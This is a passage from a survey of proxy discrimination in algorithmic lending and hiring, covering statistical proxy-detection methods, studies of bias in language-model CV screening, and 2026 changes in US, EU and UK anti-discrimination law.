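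The researchers' method breaks the model's program into parts and tests each one. It first measures how closely a part's result tracks race. It then measures the part's influence by keeping everything else about an applicant fixed, swapping in the part's result for a randomly chosen person, and counting how often the decision changes. If a part scores high enough on both tests, a person, whom the researchers call a "normative judgment oracle", decides whether its use is acceptable.

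Testing parts one by one breaks down for linear models, because there are infinitely many ways to divide up a weighted sum. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, allow a component to include any fraction of each term:

*P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1*

A component's association with the characteristic *Z* is the squared correlation between the two, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. The component counts as a proxy if both numbers reach thresholds that the investigator chooses.

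In one illustration, the first term of a two-term model has plenty of influence but is too weakly associated with *Z* to count as a proxy. The second is associated strongly enough but has too little influence. Seventy percent of the first term plus all of the second meets both criteria, so reviewing the terms separately would miss the proxy.

Geometrically, each component is an arrow whose length represents its influence, and the closer it points to the direction of *Z*, the stronger the association. The algorithm looks for the longest arrow inside a narrow cone around *Z*. The exact problem can be too hard to solve, so Yeom and colleagues also give a faster approximation. The approximation can establish that a model has no proxy, but it sometimes reports a proxy that doesn't exist.

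### A legal threshold on outputs

Swisher (2026), in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposes a legal test that does not require anyone to open the model. It measures how much the model's output reveals about a protected characteristic, using mutual information:

*I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]*

Here *X* is race, *Y* is the output, and the sum covers every combination of the two. In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 White applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information is 0.278 bits. In this case it can range from 0, where the recommendation gives no information about race, to 1, where it identifies race with certainty. If the legal ceiling were 0.1 bits, the law would presume that the model discriminates by proxy, and the firm would have to justify it. An applicant would not have to identify which of a hundred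 input fields was the proxy.

A ceiling of 0.1 bits is more lenient than it may appear. With two groups of equal size, a model could recommend 67% of one and 33% of the other and stay under the ceiling. The four-fifths rule, an American guideline that Swisher uses as a model, treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Rates of 60% and 40% would fail that rule but produce only 0.03 bits.

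Small groups would fare worse. If a group makes up 3% of applicants and a model rejects all of them while approving half of everyone else, the result is again about 0.03 bits. Swisher also suggests dividing this figure by the entropy of the protected characteristic, which is the most that any output could reveal about it, and setting the ceiling at 10%. The model in this example would score about 15%, so this version would catch it.

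Neither version would catch the bank that hides its proxy use behind equal approval rates, because equal rates make the mutual information zero. A model could also exceed the ceiling only because a relevant qualification is distributed unequally between groups. Swisher's test is therefore closer to measuring indirect discrimination than proxy use as Datta and colleagues define it, and the firm would have to show that the disparity is justified.

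### A threshold for each input

Sharma instead tests the fields before they enter the model. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods and has applied for patents covering some of them.

The test divides a field's values into regions, such as ten bands of equal size, and finds the share of people in each region who belong to a given group. It flags the field if the share in any region reaches

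*T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)*

where π is the group's share of the whole population. *B* is the strength of evidence required, expressed as how many times more common the region must be among members of the group than among other people. With *B* = 19, *T* is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population and about 0.37 for a group that makes up 3%. A flat threshold of 0.95 would be far harder to reach for the smaller group, since it would require a region to be about 614 times more common among its members.

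Sharma looks for the most revealing region because an average can hide it. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a group, and 100 applicants, 85 of them members, once used a particular community lender. A field recording who used that lender reveals almost nothing about the other 9,900, and its overall correlation with membership is only 0.16, but a flexible model can learn a separate rule for those 100 people. In one of Sharma's simulations, 86% of people in the most revealing band belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population, although the field's correlation with membership was 0.02. Both shares, 85% and 86%, exceed the threshold of 0.83 that applies at *B* = 19.

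The result depends heavily on *B*, which the firm chooses. Using Californian census data and *B* = 3, Sharma found that having no high-school diploma made education a proxy for belonging to the census category "some other race alone". The group's share was at least 0.29, just above the threshold of 0.28. With *B* = 19, the threshold would have been 0.72 and education would not have counted as a proxy.

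Testing fields separately also misses combinations. If eight independent facts are each 1.5 times as common in a group as outside it, having all eight is about 26 times as common in the group, but none of them would be flagged alone. Sharma acknowledges this limit and relies on separate checks of outcomes to deal with combinations.

Lenders rely on estimates of race, and errors in those estimates blur the differences between regions. A region where 95% of people belong to a group may appear to have 86%. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to compensate. That correction fails for zip code, one of the fields a lender would most want to test, if the lender estimated race from addresses.

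When a field fails, Sharma proposes adjusting it instead of deleting it. A second model, the adjuster, uses a person's other fields to calculate an amount to add to that field. It is trained to make the most revealing region less revealing, with a penalty for large changes. In the census data, deleting education reduced the AUC of a model predicting high incomes from 0.896 to 0.887. Depending on the settings, one kind of adjuster kept between 51% and 89% of education's contribution while noticeably reducing its proxy capacity.

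The weakness of this design is that the adjuster calculates its correction entirely from fields that the final model also receives. In principle, a flexible enough model could learn to calculate the same correction, subtract it and recover the original field. The adjusted field would pass Sharma's test on its own, but the full set of inputs would reveal as much as before.

### Hiring decisions without names

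Studies of hiring models have tested whether clues to sex and ethnicity change decisions, as well as whether the clues are readable. Tan and colleagues gave their Singaporean CVs to 18 language models, which compared each one with an otherwise identical CV that had no added clues. Averaged over the models, CVs with clues to a Chinese man ranked highest of the eight groups, and those with clues to an Indian man or woman ranked lowest. The gap in win rates between the best and worst groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. The clues influenced the decisions and were strongly associated with ethnicity, so this looks like proxy use.

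However, the models might have valued some clues as qualifications, since a robotics club, for example, may suggest technical skill. In a further test, the researchers varied only the languages on the CV, having already excluded jobs that required a particular language. The version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four models. The robotics club therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a model might still have treated Mandarin as useful in a Singaporean office.

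In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) compared how wording and explicit signs of sex affect salary estimates. They made a male and a female version of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five language models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. In another experiment, on 300 CVs, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Four models each played two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior one. Describing a candidate in stereotypically male terms, such as "decisive" instead of "empathetic", raised the estimate in all eight cases, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Deleting names and pronouns would therefore have left much of the gap in place.

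Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, instead used candidate profiles that stated these characteristics outright. Across 177 occupations, models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Keita and colleagues found the opposite gender effect for salaries, although the two studies used different models and tasks. A model that infers a candidate's sex from a CV could therefore help or harm women, depending on the model and the task.

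The wording experiment also doesn't show what the models were responding to. The male versions of the CVs might describe a "technical lead" where the female versions had a "people manager", and a model could predict higher pay for the first job without inferring the candidate's sex. To find out, an investigator would have to change the model's internal estimate of sex without changing the words, much as Karvonen and Marks did with race.

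## Which proxies United States law forbids

In the United States, the federal rules on using zip code to assess a borrower differ between mortgages and personal loans. The Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages, lets a borrower challenge a neutral criterion because of its effect on a protected group. The main federal statute for personal loans is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since July 21, 2026, the regulation under that Act has not allowed claims based on effects, and it forbids a proxy only if someone meant to favour or harm people because of a protected characteristic. Employers can still face claims based on effects, though the Justice Department wants to narrow them. Some states define proxies more broadly than federal law.

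### The credit rule of April 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Congress passed it in 1974 to cover sex and marital status, and added race and most of the others in 1976. The Act does not mention disparate impact. The Federal Reserve Board, which at the time wrote the regulation implementing the Act, added an "effects test" in 1977. It relied on committee reports, including one in which senators wrote that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices as well as its motives. The test brought the usual disparate-impact claim, with its stages of justification and alternatives, into lending.

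The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of April 22, deleted the effects test and added a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for one. To break the law under a new official comment, a neutral criterion must "function as" a proxy for a protected characteristic, and somebody must have designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of that characteristic. The agency was following a 2025 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them hostile, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

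The new rule forbids a manager at a lender from putting postcode into the scoring model in order to turn away Black applicants. If the manager includes postcode because it predicts default, the rule allows it, no matter how many Black applicants it excludes and even if another field would have predicted default equally well.

The neural network that estimates race from postcode, school and phrasing is a harder case. Its race feature is a proxy in any ordinary sense, but nobody designed it with any intention. A borrower might argue that a lender that found the feature and kept it "applied" it with the forbidden intention, but that argument would fail if courts followed *Feeney*.

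The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, reads the Act in the same way. It gave its opinion, *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), on June 12 to the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces the Act. The opinion accepts that a creditor discriminates intentionally by choosing a neutral trait in the belief that it correlates with a protected one. It borrows an example from an age discrimination case, in which an employer targets workers with a particular pension status, assuming they are older. It also quotes an appeals court that listed grey hair as a proxy for age, and service dogs and wheelchairs as proxies for disability. In each example, someone picks the trait in order to reach the group.

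According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the protected characteristic must be a conscious factor in the creditor's decision. The Office also reasons that if a creditor takes no account of a characteristic, the decision would be the same had the characteristic been different. A human lender is usually aware of the characteristics that affect a decision, but a lender using a neural network may not be. Changing the race estimate inside the model might turn a refusal into an approval even if nobody at the lender knew that the estimate existed, much as neutralising a race direction changed hiring decisions in the work of Karvonen and Marks. The estimate would then have caused the refusal without anyone consciously considering it, and the Office's emphasis on intention suggests that the lender would win.

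### The agency's reasons, and its answer on AI

The CFPB's main argument concerns the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which has no phrase about results like those in the employment and housing discrimination laws. The Supreme Court has paid close attention to such phrases when finding disparate-impact liability in several statutes that did not originally name it. Employers may not "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race or age, and landlords and sellers may not "otherwise make unavailable" a home. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of actors, and when that reading fits the law's purpose.

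Opponents of the rule can also find their best argument in the same decision. The Court allowed disparate-impact claims under section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending. That section forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race and other characteristics. Its prohibition is worded much like the credit statute and contains no phrase about results.

The CFPB replies that the provisions near section 805 support reading it to ban more than intentional discrimination. One of them protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and appraisers would not need this protection if the law banned only intentional discrimination. The exceptions in the credit statute instead let lenders do things that might otherwise count as open discrimination, such as asking about marital status to establish their legal rights. The distinction is reasonable,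 but the Court said very little about the wording of section 805, so it is hard to know how much the neighbouring provisions mattered.

The agency also has policy reasons: it fears that lenders will consider race to avoid liability, or will hold back from new methods because they cannot predict the effects on each group. It also thinks that adjusting outcomes by race could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Opponents pointed out that the proposal gave no examples of lenders doing this. They added that giving one person a loan does not normally prevent another person from getting one, so credit differs from competition for a fixed number of jobs or university places.

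Many commenters told the CFPB that disparate-impact claims matter most for automated credit models, where intent is especially hard to prove. The agency replied that neutral policies can still be unlawful if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination. It added that liability for effects makes AI more burdensome to build and use, which could limit its use in widening access to credit. It regarded the gap left without disparate-impact claims as Congress's choice. This reply covers a lender that uses a model as a pretext for discrimination, but not a model that develops a proxy on its own, where there may be no pretext to expose.

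Some lenders asked whether they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their results, as other laws may require. The agency declined to answer in the regulation, saying that the guidance would have to be too detailed and that it had no authority over the other laws. The rule doesn't ban these estimates, but it doesn't give lenders the assurance they asked for. This matters to a lender that wants to train a probe for race, because it would need the estimates as labels. The agency also left the courts to decide whether statistics alone could ever establish disparate treatment.

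### The critics' reading of the Act

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which publishes guidance for consumer lawyers, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It argues that Congress modelled the credit statute on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact. Congress used the phrase "on the basis of" three years after the Court had used it in *Griggs*. Regulators then read the Act the same way for almost fifty years, under presidents of both parties.

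Other critics who wrote to the CFPB also pointed to the Act's provision on punitive damages, which tells courts to consider how far a creditor's violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB responds that the provision might refer to degrees of intention, and counts reckless disregard of the law as a form of intentional behaviour. This answer is strained, because lawyers usually treat recklessness as less than intention. However, an unintentional violation need not involve disparate impact, since a lender can also break the Act's procedural rules by mistake.

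The government's lawyers have not always agreed about the Act. In 2018, the Office of Legal Counsel told the CFPB informally that the disparate-impact reading was reasonable. The Office says it was answering a different question, because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. It is also unclear how many appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act. The CFPB counts two, though it says neither analysed the Act's text, while the Office says none has squarely decided the point.

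In 2024 the Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The decision helped the CFPB justify abandoning an old interpretation, but it also means judges need not accept the new one. A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act and ask the court to reject the agency's reading. However, the Act excuses creditors for things they do in good faith conformity with the CFPB's official rules, a provision the Office mentions in a footnote for another purpose. A lender could therefore lose the argument about what the Act means and still try to avoid liability for what it did while the rule was in force.

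Opponents, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), have also challenged the rule itself in a lawsuit filed in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. In its complaint, NFHA (2026) accuses the CFPB of dismantling some of the Act's fundamental protections. According to NCLC, the suit also challenges how the agency made the rule, including its cost-benefit analysis, its 32-day comment period and the authority of its acting director. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

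The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, as NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them. Both suits also cover two other parts of the rule, in which the CFPB narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

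A plaintiff could win on procedural grounds without the court deciding whether the Act covers disparate impact. If the court struck down the rule only because the CFPB had explained it badly, the agency could reissue it with a fuller explanation.

### Mortgages and rented homes

The credit rule does not change the Fair Housing Act. Under that Act, a borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim over a mortgage, home equity loan or home repair loan, but not over a credit card, car loan or ordinary personal loan. The same zip code feature could therefore be lawful in one of a bank's models and unlawful in another. Banks that sell both kinds of loan have a reason to keep testing their mortgage models for disparities, whether or not they test their other models.

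The *Inclusive Communities* decision limited housing claims by requiring a plaintiff to trace the disparity to a particular policy, because the Court wanted to avoid pushing businesses towards racial quotas. A statistical gap alone is not enough. A tenant or borrower challenging a scoring model can name the model as the policy, but proving that it caused the gap would usually require access to the model or to a large set of its decisions.

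The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has been withdrawing its support for such claims. In a September 2025 memorandum, it gave priority to cases of intentional discrimination (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). In January 2026 it proposed to repeal its 2013 disparate-impact regulation, which sets out what each side must prove (HUD 2026). Repeal would not change the statute or overrule the Supreme Court, but Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts that claims would become more complex and harder to win, with courts left to work out the details.

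### Hiring and the narrowing of *Griggs*

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs*, a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were still unlawful because Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation". Congress wrote this disparate-impact liability into the statute in 1991, so the government can't argue that employment law lacks it.

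On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department proposed a much narrower reading. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), its Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The Office argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to get the right numbers. To avoid this conflict with equal protection, it would use disparate impact only to "smoke out" practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The worker would have to prove that the practice, not an outside factor, caused the disparity, and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one.

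The Office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job. It would probably treat a model that an employer had trained to predict job performance similarly, along with any proxies the model had learned to use. A rejected applicant might also struggle to prove causation. If a model marks applicants down for gaps in their work history, the employer could say that unequal access to childcare caused the disparity and the model only recorded it.

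*Griggs* fits this theory awkwardly, because the Court imposed liability even though the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that this finding was doubtful. The company had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, so it was certainly reasonable to suspect intentional discrimination. But the Supreme Court didn't rest its decision on that suspicion, and its statement that a lack of bad intent is no excuse would make little sense if it had.

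Critics therefore doubt that the opinion changes much in court. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) says it "does not, and cannot, make new law". *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) agrees that it does not bind judges and cannot displace *Griggs* or the 1991 amendments. The opinion matters more for federal enforcement. The president had already directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) notes. Workers who want to challenge a hiring model over its effects will mostly have to find their own lawyers.

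### Intent when software does the screening

*Mobley v. Workday* shows why the type of claim matters. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

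In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Workday had argued that it merely supplied a tool, but the judge held that Mobley had plausibly described the company as an agent of employers who had handed their traditional job of rejecting candidates to its software. She warned that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

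Mobley could not see inside the software, but at that stage his disparate-impact claims needed only a plausible link between the screening and the pattern of rejections. If Title VII covered only intentional discrimination, a worker like him would have to find evidence of someone's intent before getting access to the company's records. The judge ruled on Mobley's allegations and did not decide whether the software discriminated.

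In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. That claim falls under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument is weaker there, because courts review classifications by age far more leniently than those by race.

### When helping a group counts as using a proxy

The Constitution restricts governments directly, and it matters to private firms because Congress cannot require them to do what the Constitution forbids. Under the Equal Protection Clause, a neutral criterion does not become a racial classification just because it tracks race. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor excluded bilingual Latino jurors, saying he doubted they would accept the official translation of Spanish testimony. The Supreme Court accepted this as a race-neutral reason. Justice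 O'Connor wrote that the Clause does not apply to such an explanation unless it is based on race, "no matter how closely tied or significantly correlated to race" it may be. Banks and colleagues conclude that the Court would probably not treat a model's reconstruction of race as a racial classification either. They also think it is nearly incoherent to look for a human intention behind a complex model's output.

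By contrast, a person who tries to correct the model does have an intention. In July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal agencies a memorandum on discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. It defined "unlawful proxies" as neutral criteria that an organisation selects because they correlate with a protected characteristic, or uses with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people because of that characteristic. The CFPB later used very similar language in its credit rule.

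The memorandum's examples nearly all involve efforts to increase diversity. They include asking job applicants about their "lived experience" or "cultural competence" in a way that amounts to assessing their racial background, recruiting in particular places because of their racial make-up, and asking applicants to describe obstacles they have overcome if the purpose is to favour a racial group. Hellman does not count a college's preference for first-generation students as a proxy for race, but under the memorandum the college's motive could make it one.

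The Justice Department still uses the idea of a proxy, but on the intentional account. In principle this applies in both directions, so a lender may not use postcode either to exclude Black borrowers or to attract them. In its Title VII opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel says that race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. The Supreme Court has not held this. In support, the Office cites a recent voting rights case and Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case.

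The voting rights case, *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), may still indicate where the Court is heading. Congress amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 so that plaintiffs could win by showing discriminatory results. In *Callais*, the Court narrowed that test to cases where the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Five weeks later, in another voting case, a majority referred to "our colorblind Constitution". Banks and colleagues observe that the 1982 amendment was perhaps the clearest instruction Congress ever gave to consider racial effects. If that instruction was not enough, they see no obvious reason why the less explicit disparate-impact rules in other fields would be safer.

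An employer might test a screening model, find that it selects White applicants much more often than Black ones, and retrain it or pick another model to narrow the gap. A court could treat this as discrimination against the White applicants, on the reasoning of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city.

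Scholars disagree about how far *Ricci* extends to models. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang expect courts to see most technical methods for improving fairness as affirmative action. Pauline Kim argues that correcting a model with race in mind does not classify anyone by race. In *Ricci*, the firefighters had studied for months, and the city threw out the results only after it had seen who passed. An employer that compares several models before using any of them takes away nothing that anyone has already earned, and seems to be in a stronger position. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's approach, that difference might not help if the employer's purpose was to change the racial balance.

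The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets companies offer special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups "to meet special social needs". For decades, a programme could require its borrowers to share a characteristic such as race or sex. Since July 2026, a new rule has barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. The rule's wording also seems to cover a neutral criterion, such as living in a formerly redlined district, as a proxy if the lender chose it to reach Black borrowers.

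### States that define or list proxies

The federal changes leave state discrimination laws in place. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. NFHA (2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. A national lender that drops its disparate impact tests because of the CFPB's rule could therefore still face state claims over the same personal loans, unless the federal government overrides the states.

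Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. The same amendment forbids them to use AI that has the effect of discriminating. Naming zip codes makes the law easy to understand, but the ban on discriminatory effects would have to cover substitutes such as school or commuting distance. The words "as a proxy" also leave room for argument about whether an employer may use zip codes to find workers who live nearby.

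California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with" a protected basis. This is close to the simplest statistical definition, and it requires neither a history of discrimination nor intent. The regulations forbid automated systems and selection criteria, including proxies, only if they discriminate on a protected basis, and employers keep their usual defences. An employer's efforts to test for bias, or the lack of them, count as relevant evidence, so testing that creates legal risk under the Justice Department's approach could help an employer in California.

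New Jersey has focused on the effects of a practice. In December 2025 its civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules cover employment, housing, lending and other areas. Under rules like these, a court can find a practice unlawful without deciding which of the factors it uses is a proxy.

California's definition is the easiest of these to apply to a model's internal features. A direction in a hiring model's activations that separates Black from White applicants is closely correlated with race, and it could plausibly count as a "characteristic or category" even though no field on the application form corresponds to it. The regulators probably did not have anything like this in mind. They gave no figure for how close the correlation must be, so an employer that found fifty such directions, with varying degrees of correlation,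 would have to choose its own cut-off.

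## Which proxies European and British law forbids

In the European Union and Britain, a lender can discriminate directly without intending to, and without any record of its applicants' race or sex. If it refuses people by a criterion closely enough tied to a protected characteristic, a court will treat the refusal as if the lender had used the characteristic itself. The lender then generally has no defence, even if the criterion predicts default well. There are exceptions, such as direct age discrimination in Britain, which firms are allowed to justify. When the tie is looser, a borrower may only be able to claim indirect discrimination, which the lender can try to justify by showing that its criterion is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. European and British courts have given different answers on how close the tie must be for discrimination to count as direct.

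### Pregnancy and pension age

In *Dekker*, a leading case from 1990, a Dutch youth training centre refused to hire Elisabeth Dekker because she was pregnant, although its own selection committee had recommended her. The centre's insurer would not reimburse her maternity-leave benefits, and the centre could not afford a replacement. The EU's Court of Justice held that the refusal was direct sex discrimination, whatever the cost to the centre, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant.

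In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he paid 75p. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but the House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the council had directly discriminated on the basis of sex.

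The UK Supreme Court restated the British rule in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017). A criterion that "exactly corresponds" with a protected characteristic is a proxy for it, and using such a proxy is direct discrimination even without a hostile motive.

Weerts and colleagues explain that for the match to be exact enough, everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. Eastleigh's council let men over 65 swim free, but that did not help its case, because only men lost out from the unequal pension ages.

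Under this rule, using most statistical proxies is not direct discrimination. The veterans' preference in *Feeney* would not be direct sex discrimination in Britain, since many of the people it disadvantaged were men. A lender that marked down a postcode where 60% of borrowers are Black would not be directly discriminating by race either, because White residents would lose points too. Claimants could still allege indirect discrimination in both cases.

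In 2018 the UK Supreme Court heard a case about a Northern Irish bakery that had refused to make a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The trial judge had found that support for gay marriage could not be separated from sexual orientation. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the slogan also benefited gay people's families and friends and others who supported gay marriage. It found that the bakers had objected to the message and not to the customer.

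### A district that stands for ethnicity

The Court of Justice has accepted that a proxy can match a protected group more loosely and still amount to direct discrimination. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), it considered an electricity company that hung its customers' meters six or seven metres up on pylons in mainly Roma districts, and below two metres elsewhere. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in one of these districts, complained that she could not check her meter. She was not Roma, and neither were some of her neighbours. The Court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The law would then also protect the residents who were not Roma.

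The Bulgarian court had to decide why the company hung meters high, but the Court of Justice pointed to some relevant evidence. The company did so only in districts known to be mainly Roma. It had asserted in other cases that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering, and when the Bulgarian court asked for evidence of the damage, it replied that the damage was common knowledge. If such facts raised a presumption of discrimination, the company would have to prove that ethnicity had played no part. The Court added that a company's refusal to disclose information must not undermine the law. According to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to lower the meters before the Bulgarian court gave judgment.

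This burden of proof could help a borrower who cannot see inside a lender's model. If the borrower showed that refusals were concentrated in districts known to be mainly Black, and the lender would not explain how its model treated postcode, a court might presume discrimination. The lender would then have to prove that race had not influenced the scores, which would be difficult if it had never examined the model's internal features. But the borrower would still need enough evidence to raise the presumption, and would be unlikely to find any as useful as the electricity company's remarks about Roma.

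The Court took a narrower view in *Jyske Finans* (2017). According to training slides from ERA, an academy for European lawyers, a Danish credit company demanded extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court found no direct discrimination based on ethnic origin, because people born in the same country may belong to different ethnic groups.

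In December 2025 the Court returned to the question in *Slagelse*, which concerned a Danish law meant to reduce public housing in poor areas where more than half the residents were "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". The Court's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), explains that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough to establish someone's ethnic origin. But the Danish criterion could still be directly linked to ethnic origin even though it covered many ethnic groups, and the documents prepared for the legislation could help to show this. The Court left the Danish court to decide whether there was such a link.

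Atrey (2026), in *Addressing Xenophobia in EU Law*, objects that this reasoning removes the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. "Non-Western" is neutral on its face, and Atrey thinks its link to ethnicity is weaker than the link between the Bulgarian districts and the Roma. On Atrey's reading, direct discrimination now depends on the actual basis for a distinction, regardless of its wording or any intent to discriminate.

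That reading would help a claimant who found a feature representing race in a lender's model. The official criterion is the score, but the actual basis for a refusal could include the model's estimate of race. Nobody has yet tested this argument in the Court of Justice, and *Slagelse* concerned a law written by people. British courts may consider the ruling but need not follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

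### A framework for models

Writing before *Slagelse*, Weerts and colleagues looked for the clearest cases in which an algorithm discriminates directly. They distinguish inherent discrimination, which uses a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, from subjective discrimination, in which the characteristic influences someone's thinking, perhaps subconsciously. *Dekker* and *James* are cases of the first kind. They set the second kind aside because judges have decided those cases intuitively, without developing a test that would work for a machine.

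To prove inherent discrimination, a claimant would have to establish both proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity here means that the model contains one or more criteria that are, alone or in combination, inextricably linked to the protected characteristic. Correlation is not enough. Proxy use means that the model applied those criteria and so treated the claimant less favourably.

The researchers explain the inextricable link by asking whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the characteristic. Dekker would not have been pregnant if she were not a woman, and Mr James would have reached pension age if he were a woman. They infer from cases like these that the law requires a deterministic relationship, not just a probabilistic one, though they acknowledge that no court has said so.

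One of their own examples, *WABE* (2021), fits this requirement poorly. The Court of Justice held that an employer could be discriminating directly if it banned only large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief, because some religions require a head covering. But the ban would also affect an employee who wore a large political badge, so the British test would seem to exclude this case.

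For proxy use, the criterion must have had a significant influence on the result and been more than part of the background, but it need not have been the main cause. Weerts and colleagues imagine a women-only gym that dismisses an employee for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She had access to the room because she is a woman, but she lost her job because of the theft, so her sex was only part of the background.

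A simple proxy is a single criterion, such as pregnancy, while a complex proxy combines several. Suppose a boys' school started to admit girls in a particular year. Attendance alone and age alone are weak evidence of a person's sex, but anyone who attended the school and is old enough to have left before that year must be male. The researchers expect courts to recognise at least some complex proxies, but cannot say how complicated a combination a court would accept.

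A trial of the test for simple proxies used data on 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The field most strongly associated with sex recorded each person's relationship to the householder. Its mutual information with sex was only 0.271, on a scale where 1 would mean the two were interchangeable. But the category "husband" contained 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contained 2,328 women and three men. Categories such as "own child" were mixed, which lowered the score for the whole field. An auditor who checked only the field's score could miss two categories that are almost certainly proxies.

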